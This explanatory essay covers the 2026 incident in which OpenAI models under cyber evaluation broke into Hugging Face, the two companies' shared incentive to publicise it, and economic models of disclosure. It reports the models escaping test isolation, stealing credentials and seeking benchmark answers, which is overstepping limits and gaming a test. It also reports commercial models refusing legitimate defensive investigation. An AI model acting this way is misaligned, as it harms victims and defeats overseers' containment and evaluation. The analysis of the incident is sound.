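# When AI incident victims and perpetrators share an incentive to publicize

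## What happened between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and why was the publicity questioned?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. When one company's system harms another organisation, those two parties know most of the facts. The company is the perpetrator, which implies neither intent nor criminal guilt, and the organisation whose systems, data or users suffered is the victim. Outsiders usually assume that the two have opposed interests and will correct each other's accounts. The perpetrator would like the event to look small or unavoidable, and the victim will object if it was neither. This check weakens when they have a shared incentive to publicize, meaning that both gain if the incident becomes known in a particular form, such as one that shows how capable the AI is.

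In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the two companies presented the event as a partnership.

### The two companies and the test

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and develops frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. It keeps their trained parameters private, and customers use the models over the internet. Hugging Face, based in New York, runs a site where people share AI models and the data used to train and test them. Many of the models there are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. He was announcing, about seven weeks after the break-in, that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9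 billion.

A cyber-capability evaluation measures how well a model can attack computer systems by counting how many hacking problems it solves. OpenAI was using *ExploitGym* (2026), a test that researchers from four academic institutions had published in May. The software developer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes it as 898 tasks built from real flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the model has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack, then prove that it succeeded by running a command on the target machine and copying out a secret string. The two best performers in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved only 157 and 120 tasks within a two-hour limit. A model that obtained the solutions elsewhere could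 score well without building the attacks itself.

Developers run such tests with reduced safeguards because full safeguards would distort the results. Commercial models refuse many hacking requests, and separate filter programs, called classifiers, block others. A low score with these safeguards on might reflect them more than the model's skill. OpenAI gave this reason in its August technical report on the incident, where it said it wants to know a model's underlying capabilities before release so that it can design suitable protections. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, called the practice "totally normal".

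The arrangement removes one layer of protection by design and relies on another, the isolation of the test environment. In July that isolation failed, and the models reached the internet and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared the incident to a teacher locking a student in a room for the weekend with instructions to find out how badly he can behave. The student gets out, goes to the teacher's house and steals the answer key.

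### What the companies disclosed, and when

The intrusion ran from July 10 to July 13. On the first day, according to OpenAI's technical report, the models collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Over the next three days, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its live service.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the incident. On July 16, it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site but was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. It described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", meaning software that chooses and carries out its own steps. It named no culprit because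 it did not know who was responsible, or whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. It had reported the matter to law enforcement.

Much of the notice was about the models Hugging Face used to investigate the attack. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company concluded that defenders should have such a model ready in advance, but added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated this point, still without identifying a culprit.

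OpenAI had read the notice too. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 19 it received an alert about odd activity in its research systems. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the models had left behind, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after its own break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event. This sequence comes from OpenAI's own report, though Hugging Face was in a position to dispute it.

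On July 21, OpenAI (2026) published a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It attributed the intrusion to a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said they had been running with reduced safeguards. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". OpenAI said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened and to help people "calibrate on what models are now capable of". It conceded that it needed stronger containment and monitoring. It also invited security teams to apply for access to its models for defensive work, and reported that Hugging Face had already joined that program.

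The post ends with a statement from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. He expressed gratitude for the collaboration and wrote that the incident proved something his company had long believed: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He thought the solution was open collaboration and broad access to AI for every defender. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thanked Hugging Face on social media "for the partnership on this". In a separate statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*, Delangue said the sophistication of the attack had made his company suspect that it came from a frontier laboratory, and added, "Turns out it did!" He also said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

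OpenAI's post, with Delangue's endorsement inside it, is a joint account: a version of an incident that victim and perpetrator publish or endorse together.

### The complaint

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, published the same day, includes a section labeled "The other side". News reports usually put objections there, but this section contains praise from the victim's side, with Delangue commending OpenAI's cooperation. Readers had few other sources. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew of the event only because both companies had chosen to disclose it, and that no existing policy on the risks of frontier models would have forced them to.

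Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer of the cloud storage company Box, was among those suspicious of the publicity. "The PR spin is a little too clean. Both companies look great," she wrote in a comment reprinted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* In her view, OpenAI could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open collaboration while serving as a prominent reference customer.

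Two other critics criticized only OpenAI. Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected above all to the word "partnership". By her account, Hugging Face had caught someone exploiting its security flaws and then learned it was OpenAI. She would have expected talk of prison, but the press was discussing model capabilities. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the post was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He wrote that if he had done the same thing, lawyers would have drafted his press release. He thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in lowering the guardrails, isolating the models badly and failing to watch them closely enough to stop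 them.

None of the three denied that the break-in happened, and only Ceylan's complaint concerns the victim's gain as well as the perpetrator's. Gebru and Hutchins describe a familiar problem, a company presenting its own failure in the best light, which an injured party would ordinarily contradict. Ceylan's point is more troubling because a victim that also gains from the publicity has little reason to contradict the company.

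Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, also objected to the idea that the AI had gone "rogue". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this language deflects some of the blame from OpenAI, since "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". The objection is fair, but it applies partly to the headline writers who used the word. OpenAI did not use it in its post, where it described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal and stated outright that it had left its usual safeguards off.

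### Three claims in one dispute

The argument that followed ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest of the three theories is that the companies invented the incident. It was nonetheless popular. Willison counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion, and Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, had the impression that most commenters suspected a stunt. Alderson observed that Hugging Face published its notice five days before OpenAI's post and did not name OpenAI, which would be an odd way to launch a joint campaign. A hoax would also have required Hugging Face to alarm its own users and make a false report to law enforcement. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the stunt theory "ridiculous" on similar grounds.

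Willison replied to the sceptics that they now had to include Hugging Face in their conspiracy theories. His reply relies on the usual assumption that a victim's confirmation makes the perpetrator's story credible. This is a good argument against the claim that the break-in was invented, because the victim would have to be willing to lie. It is much weaker against suspicions that don't require anyone to lie.

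The second claim is that the incident was real, but that the companies framed it to suit them both by choosing which true facts to stress and which words to use. A column in TechCentral.ie granted that the event was "not a ball of smoke" but found it "very flattering to OpenAI" to describe it as an AI escaping containment. The fullest version, which also covers the victim, is in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The essay argues that anyone could predict OpenAI's preferred story, but that Hugging Face was "equally interested in spinning it", as a proof that open-weight AI is good. It accepts the company's statement as true but objects that the emphasis was misleading, because Delangue had passed on commentary that credited the Chinese model with a heroic defence, when the model had only examined the records afterwards and had not identified the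 attacker.

Platformer doubted that OpenAI gains from any of this, since any benefit can hardly outweigh the risk of a model that its maker cannot control. That is probably right about the incident as a whole, but OpenAI could still have had reason to prefer one accurate account of it over another. By July 20, the incident had already happened and Hugging Face had made the break-in public, so OpenAI could only choose how to describe it.

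The third claim is that the incident was real and the companies described it fairly. On this view, the post stressed the models' capability because that was the most newsworthy part. Shea-Blymyer, who has no stake in either company's account, said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that even "rogue" was defensible if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended. The order of the disclosures gives this view some support. Hugging Face was already describing a new kind of autonomous attacker on July 16, before it knew whose models were involved, so that emphasis cannot have come from OpenAI. Even if the companies' account was fair, however, that would not explain why OpenAI came forward. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face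 Incident* offers a generous reading, in which the company deserves credit for openness, and a less generous one, in which it confessed before law enforcement could discover its role.

The second and third claims are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a fair account and a convenient one can contain the same sentences and differ in what they leave out. On July 21, only the two companies knew what had been left out. Both later added to the first account and corrected parts of it. In October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that observers had uncritically accepted a story written by the industry. He was wrong to deny that the agents had been hacking, since OpenAI's technical report describes them doing so, but his criticism of observers does not depend on that denial.

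People who suspect two companies of framing an incident to suit themselves can easily start to suspect a plot, so it helps to distinguish aligned disclosure from collusive disclosure. In aligned disclosure, the parties' accounts agree because their interests agree, whether or not they have an arrangement. Collusive disclosure is aligned disclosure based on an explicit or tacit agreement to publish, omit or misstate facts. Two companies can produce aligned disclosure without communicating, if each stresses what helps it and leaves out what helps neither.

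Delangue's quotation shows that OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated on the post, but not that they agreed on what to leave out, and no evidence has emerged that they agreed to mislead anyone. Some evidence suggests they did not. The Record noted on July 21 that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, which would be surprising if they had rehearsed a story. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reported that by July 25 Delangue was publicly pressing OpenAI to release the details of the hack and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence.

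## What did each company stand to gain or lose from publicity?

OpenAI and Hugging Face run different businesses, so they could want the same story for different reasons. The break-in also harmed both companies, and its effects should be distinguished from the effects of publishing it in a particular form. For example, OpenAI would have had to repair its test systems even if nobody outside had heard of the incident, but the incident could win it customers only if it was publicized.

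### OpenAI: capable models and a costly pause

OpenAI's clearest possible gain was evidence that its models' hacking skills work outside a test. In its July 21 post, OpenAI cited an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models were increasingly able to sustain long, complex attacks. OpenAI then wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". Three days later, its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the incident highlighted how good the models were at cybersecurity (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

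OpenAI also sells defensive products. Its trusted access program, which the July post promoted, gives approved defenders cyber capabilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. Brockman later called the incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" in *The Defender's Window* and listed ten steps for worried organisations. Several involve OpenAI's products, though he noted that competitors sell such tools too. In September OpenAI started an initiative to help water utilities, local governments and other essential services defend themselves, and announced more than 35 partner products and services alongside it. OpenAI already offered cyber models to selected defenders before July, so it did not start this business in response to the break-in. None of these announcements shows how many customers the incident brought.

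The effect on investors is even less certain. A September story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd listed OpenAI among the firms "preparing for mega IPOs", or very large first sales of shares to the public. Buyers would presumably welcome proof that OpenAI's models are powerful but worry about proof that it lost control of them, and no evidence shows which mattered more.

The losses are better documented, though mostly by OpenAI itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the models the company planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring system would need roughly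 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The incident does not account for all of these losses, because OpenAI also slowed down in response to preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy.

A reputation for dangerous models could also hurt a company in 2026. Platformer reported that AI safety experts thought the Hugging Face attack showed capability at that Critical level, where OpenAI's policy requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Forlini noted that the Trump administration had effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June over security concerns. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity about its models' capabilities simply helped OpenAI, because the same claim that attracts customers could persuade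 officials to stop a release.

Finally, the admission exposed OpenAI to official inquiries and lawsuits. Hugging Face had already reported a crime by an unknown attacker, and OpenAI's post identified the attacker.

### Hugging Face: an argument for open models

Hugging Face depends on people sharing models freely, and in July that freedom looked politically at risk. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. News of an AI that hacks companies might have strengthened the case for restrictions, because people can sometimes strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and its developer cannot recall the copies.

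Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls Hugging Face's notice a "masterful parry and riposte". The notice describes a powerful AI breaking in, then closed models refusing to help because of their safeguards, and finally an open-weight model doing the job. The incident could have damaged the case for open models, but the notice turned it into an argument for them. Delangue had already disputed the idea that closed models are safer for cybersecurity, in an interview with Turing Post.

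The argument spread quickly. On July 24, a group of companies led by Nvidia published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. On July 27, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 companies and other organisations, including Hugging Face and Microsoft, pledged to develop open tools for cyber defence. In its announcement, quoted by Perrigo, Nvidia said the incident "showed a practical truth": defenders are constrained when they cannot run advanced AI on their own machines. Platformer thought the alliance was mostly a lobbying effort. It also observed that the security argument has limits, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot suspend an attacker's account as a closed-model company can.

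Hugging Face also stood to gain more directly. OpenAI admitted it to the trusted access program. Delangue requested $100 million in computing power to "help the Hugging Face community build powerful cyber defenses", so his own users would have benefited first. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request when TechSpot covered it. Hugging Face also won some sympathy. Most visible comments under its notice are friendly, and several praise its use of an open model.

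But Hugging Face also had to tell its users about its own weaknesses. A malicious dataset had exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, and the intruder had then moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach staff within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that it had responded more slowly at weekends. It apologised for the disruption and advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys to their accounts. Alderson noted that a site that runs so much untrusted code has "an enormous attack surface". Customers could have drawn the same conclusion, though there are no figures on whether any left.

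Hugging Face may have had to disclose the incident. In an August 2 interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue called telling the authorities and the public "kind of like a mandatory disclosure". If he was right, the company could choose only its wording and emphasis.

The weaknesses also gave Hugging Face a reason to stress how extraordinary the attacker was, though Alexander does not mention it. Being breached by something nobody has faced before looks less careless than leaving two holes in its upload software. OpenAI could benefit from the same emphasis, since losing control of an exceptionally capable model is less embarrassing than losing an ordinary one. The two companies' interests agreed most closely on this point, and they did not need to coordinate to act on it.

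### How a log analyst became a defender

Alexander's sharpest complaint is that GLM-5.2 received credit for a defence when it "just looked over a transcript after the fact".

Hugging Face's July 16 notice supports most of this. The company's detection system flagged the intrusion using a language model, which the company did not name, to separate security alerts from background noise. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days, but Hugging Face did not claim that GLM-5.2 had detected or stopped anything.

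Alexander goes too far in denying that GLM-5.2 was a defender at all. The model helped with the investigation, and finding out which credentials an intruder has taken is part of shutting the intruder out. Hugging Face reported that it had removed the attacker from its systems, and OpenAI agreed that Hugging Face's team and agents had "detected and stopped the activity".

Journalists soon credited the model with a larger role. On July 20, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used it "to detect the attack and understand its scope". Perrigo wrote in Time that the company could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, but the notice contradicts this. On August 2, Delangue himself told CBS News that "we defended ourselves with an open model" and that the company could not have done so with a commercial service. He added that Hugging Face had used "the American version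 of a Chinese model", adapted by Nvidia. The notice doesn't mention this version and identifies the model by the label of its Chinese developer, Z.ai. Perhaps the company used both, but the American version was more convenient to mention while Washington was considering a ban.

OpenAI had little reason to correct any of this. Alexander suggests that the company was happy with a story about brilliant AI defenders, and that a heroic rescue was less likely to get it into trouble than a completely successful hack. The complaint about overcautious safeguards did not hurt OpenAI either. Fortune (2026) noted on July 29 that Hugging Face, in its later report, named the models that had refused to help as Opus and Fable, both made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

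The complaint even helped OpenAI sell trusted access, which is another way around the same safeguards. Hugging Face had advised defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, meaning one they could run themselves. In his essay, Brockman also told defenders to have an AI ready for investigations, but he meant one of OpenAI's.

### Did the incident raise the price Nvidia paid?

The largest sum anyone has connected with the incident is the $12.93 billion that Nvidia agreed on September 3 to pay for Hugging Face. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's annualised revenue of $150 million. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023. In 2025 it rejected Nvidia's offer to invest $500 million at a $7 billion valuation, reportedly because it didn't want one investor to dominate (Nolan, 2026,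 *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*). The final price was about 85% above that valuation, and the break-in happened between the two offers.

No evidence links the increase to the incident. Forlini (2026) only guessed at a connection in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, writing that she had "to imagine" the hack boosted the company's brand recognition and helped bring a big offer from Nvidia. When reporters asked Delangue why he had agreed to sell, he said that "this summer the planets aligned", which is too vague to show whether the incident mattered. Huang wrote that Delangue had come to him, and that he bought the company for the site's reach and the promise of open models. He did not mention the break-in.

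Other factors could explain the price without the publicity. Nolan pointed out that Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips, while people who download open models usually run them on Nvidia's. Analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that the price reflected the scarcity of companies like Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE reported that Salesforce had tried to buy it first, and a rival bidder can raise a price without publicity. The earlier $7 billion is a poor baseline because it was the valuation for a minority stake, and buyers normally pay extra for control. PYMNTS reported that up to $1 billion of the total was for retaining employees.

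The incident could still have had an indirect effect. It strengthened the campaign for open models, which Nvidia led, and Nvidia cited it five weeks before agreeing to the purchase. But this shows only that Nvidia found the story useful, not how much it would have paid without the incident. Journalists interpreted the timing in opposite ways. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) called the purchase "a massive validation of open-source AI" just after the hack, while the Washington Examiner's headline, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $13 billion despite OpenAI hacking*, treated the hack as an obstacle. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

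The table below separates what came from the break-in from what came from its publicity.

| Company | Gain or loss | Came from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gain: proof of capability | Publicity | OpenAI and Forlini record the claim |
| OpenAI | Gain: demand for defensive products | Publicity | Brockman promotes them; no sales figures |
| OpenAI | Gain: standing with investors | Publicity | 93.5 The Lloyd reports the planned share sale; effect unknown |
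| OpenAI | Loss: paused training, delayed research | Break-in, and concerns about Astra | OpenAI gives details |
| OpenAI | Loss: inquiries, lawsuits, possible restrictions | Mostly publicity | CBS News covers the report to the authorities; Platformer covers the Critical threshold |
| Hugging Face | Gain: argument for open models | Publicity | Perrigo describes the campaign |
| Hugging Face | Gain: trusted access | Cooperation with OpenAI | OpenAI confirms it |
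| Hugging Face | Gain: $100 million of computing power | Public pressure | ITPro reports the request; TechSpot found no agreement |
| Hugging Face | Gain: sympathy and name recognition | Publicity | Comments on the notice by Hugging Face; Forlini |
| Hugging Face | Gain: higher sale price | Unknown | Only a guess by Forlini |
| Hugging Face | Loss: exposed weaknesses, customer trust | Both | Hugging Face lists the flaws; no figures on customers |

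### The marketing-stunt claim

OpenAI's losses are the best argument against the theory that it staged the incident. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"; Weiß, 2026) collects several replies that make this argument. The AI safety commentator Robert Miles thought it obvious that no company would promote a product by saying that it sometimes escapes control and "commits multiple felonies". Another commentator pointed out that, unless Hugging Face was lying to the police, the theory means OpenAI must have thought it good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint.

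Alexander also cites the pause in training. Altman said in an interview that OpenAI had stopped training after the incident, and Alexander argues that a company would not invent an event that forced it to do so. He promises to "eat crow" if it turns out that OpenAI had to rearrange its hardware anyway and passed this off as a safety measure. The August post made the claim more specific but also gave Astra as a second reason for the slowdown. Outsiders could not observe the pause directly, but many employees could, and a false claim would have been risky because insiders were already talking to Reuters. Forlini reported in July that there was no evidence of staging and that OpenAI's safety teams were said to be alarmed.

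These replies are convincing about staging, but a company can still prefer one true account of a real incident to another. Suppose the company loses 100 units from a break-in if the public blames careless containment, and 80 if the public sees it mainly as proof of remarkable capability. The company would never stage the break-in, because it loses heavily either way, but it is 20 units better off with the second account.

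In July, TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed human error and a badly isolated test environment. OpenAI acknowledged problems with containment and monitoring that month, but wrote that the "primary lesson" was that safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". Brockman later wrote that the incident "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". That explanation may well be accurate, but OpenAI would also have preferred it to one based on human error, because it implied that the company's models were more capable than it had thought.

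### Where their interests diverged

The two companies agreed on how powerful the attacker was but not on what should happen next. Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish the complete agent traces, which record what its engineers asked the models to do and every step the models then took. He told CBS News that they would show whether the cause was "a human mistake", a fault in the system or a fault in the AI. The two accounts of the incident differ on this question. Hugging Face had little to lose from the answer, whereas OpenAI might have had to reveal its own errors and how its models behave with their safeguards reduced. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release the traces.

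They also favoured different remedies. OpenAI proposed giving its strongest cyber models to defenders it had approved. Delangue argued on CBS News that concentrating capabilities "behind closed doors" had failed, and that everyone should have access to strong open models. OpenAI eventually signed the Nvidia-led letter supporting open-weight models, though Platformer noted that it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese ones. OpenAI was not a member of the alliance when TechSpot compared the two companies' positions.

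Delangue went furthest on accountability, saying that cyberattacks must stay illegal when agents carry them out, that the companies creating the agents should answer for them, and that disclosure of such attacks should be mandatory. A victim that cared only about promoting open models or pleasing OpenAI would not have needed to raise these points. Yet in the same interview he compared the models to a dishwasher, which causes trouble if it leaks or if someone puts in the wrong product, and said that "engineers can make mistakes sometimes". TechSpot observed that he was asking for transparency and computing power instead of damages. A lawsuit might have let him legally demand the records, but a request left the decision with OpenAI.

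## What can the public learn when both informed parties want the same story?

Delangue could ask OpenAI for its records, but most outsiders did not know which records existed. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled situations like this, in which an audience has to decide what to believe and the people who know the facts care what it decides. If the audience can check what it hears, the informed parties may hide facts but cannot invent them; otherwise, they may say anything. An account of an AI incident usually includes both claims that can be checked and claims that can't. Someone with the right records could count the stolen credentials, but no record settles whether an attack was "unprecedented".

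### Why silence can give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box containing between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples after the sale and hold him to his word. But he can be vague. If the box contains seven apples, he can truthfully promise "at least three".

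The seller gains nothing by being vague. If he says "at least six", the buyer reasons that a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty.

*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a process that economists call unravelling. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that the silent firms have worse news, which gives the firm with the second-best news a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

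Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and may withhold them but not misreport them. Call the product's quality θ, the salesman's data x, and his report r(x). He could always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full truth would:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

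But a rational buyer who understands the salesman's habits cannot overestimate the product on average. Averaged over all possible data, both sides of the inequality equal E[θ], the buyer's estimate before hearing anything. Since the right side is never smaller than the left, the two must be equal everywhere. The salesman therefore conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

If this carried over to AI incidents, the public would not need the victim's help to learn what happened. A perpetrator that had ignored warnings before a break-in would gain nothing by leaving them out of its account, because readers would assume the worst about anything missing.

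### Why it often doesn't

The buyer can draw such harsh conclusions only because he knows how much the seller knows. Milgrom acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left to others the more realistic case in which the buyer cannot.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One explanation, which later models took from Dye, is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so silence doesn't always mean he is hiding something. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the audience's estimate after silence as a weighted average of its prior estimate, in case the sender knows nothing, and the average of the bad news he would hide,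 in case he knows something.

The apple example shows how much this protects a seller. Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that the seller has counted them in only half of all cases. By their formula, a buyer who hears nothing expects about 41 apples, so any seller who has counted fewer than 41 keeps quiet. Sellers can hide less when the buyer is more confident that they have counted. If they have counted in nine cases out of ten, the figure falls to about 24.

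Outsiders reading about an AI incident often do not know whether anyone warned the perpetrator beforehand, or whether the company has searched its files for warnings. A company that calls its findings preliminary, as OpenAI did on July 21, may be sincere, but it also has an innocent explanation for anything the findings leave out.

The public's attention is also limited. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item he heard, but he never learns what they were. A short public statement likewise has room for only some of the facts. When two companies rank the facts in the same order, their statements may give the public the same few items.

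The CLS Blue Sky Blog piece describes another obstacle to unravelling, a sender who does not know what its audience wants. Unravelling requires everyone to agree on which news is good. Proof of a powerful model might please investors but alarm regulators, so a company's silence about it would not clearly be a bad sign.

### When a second party brings out the truth

Courts have another safeguard because each side looks for facts that hurt the other, so the judge does not have to guess what is missing. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this safeguard is enough.

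Suppose both parties know the same facts and can prove them. The audience is naive, meaning it accepts whatever the parties prove and infers nothing from silence. It will still reach the right decision if, whenever it is about to make a wrong one, at least one party prefers the right one. That party has a motive to speak and the evidence to change the audience's mind. If both parties prefer the wrong decision, both stay quiet and the audience never finds out.

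Aligned interests are less of a problem when the audience is better informed. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated audience, which knows what facts to look for and what each party wants, may not need competing parties. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed audience, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The usual trust in a victim's account therefore depends on the victim and perpetrator having opposed interests, not just on there being two sources.

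What the public can learn also depends on what the victim knows. Delangue was asking for traces that Hugging Face did not have, so the two companies did not know the same facts. A victim cannot reveal an internal warning it has never seen, even if it is hostile to the perpetrator.

Kartik and colleagues drop the assumption of shared knowledge and find less benefit from competition. In their model, each of two senders may receive separate evidence about a question with two possible answers. Each wants to push the audience's belief up or down, and can disclose his evidence or pretend to have none. If neither disclosing nor concealing involves any expense or penalty, the first sender discloses exactly what he would have disclosed alone, so the audience gains only what the second discloses. This is true whether the two want the same conclusion or opposite ones.

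That changes when hiding evidence is risky because someone might discover it. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A sender who is only just willing to take such a risk does so because his silence leaves the audience with a better opinion of his case than he has himself. But he expects another informed party's evidence to move the audience, on average, towards what he privately believes. A second sender therefore makes hiding less rewarding, and the first discloses more.

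When disclosure costs more than silence, because of legal fees or trade secrets, the effect reverses. A sender who is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent has a better case than the audience would infer from his silence. He expects the other party's evidence to partly correct that underestimate for free, so he has less reason to pay for disclosure himself. The audience can then be worse off with two senders than with one, even if the senders are opponents.

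For AI incidents, this result offers a remedy that does not require the victim and the perpetrator to be enemies. If concealing evidence hurts each party enough, each will disclose more because the other might, even when both want the same conclusion. But the result assumes that they hold separate pieces of evidence, so it is less reassuring about a single fact that both know and neither wants to reveal.

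### When nobody can check the claims

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the audience cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied one informed sender and one receiver, whose decision affects them both. They found that the sender can credibly communicate only in broad categories. He divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reveals, in effect, which interval the truth is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired it, but the theorem was correct.)

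Suppose, for example, that a model's hacking skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that its developer always wants the public's estimate to be 10 points too high. The public cannot trust exact figures, because the developer would add 10 to each. It can trust "below 30" and "above 30", which lead it to estimate 15 and 65. A developer whose model scores exactly 30 would like the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 30 it prefers the lower estimate, and above 30 the higher one, so it reports honestly in both cases. If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the public could not trust any such message and would learn nothing.

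Crawford and Sobel also showed that, in the most informative equilibrium, talk conveys more when the speaker's and audience's preferences are more similar. Similar preferences between two speakers don't guarantee this, because both speakers may still want something different from what the audience wants.

Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999) added a second speaker. Both experts know the truth perfectly but are biased, and the audience cannot verify what either tells it. Consulting both is never beneficial if their biases point in the same direction, but always is if they point in opposite directions. In the published version (2001), the audience hears the experts one after the other. Even opposed experts do not reveal everything in a single round, but they may in a longer debate that allows rebuttal.

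This result applies to judgments, such as how sophisticated the attacker was, not to checkable facts, such as whether the break-in happened. If both companies prefer a high estimate of the attacker's sophistication, the second company's endorsement adds little to the first's.

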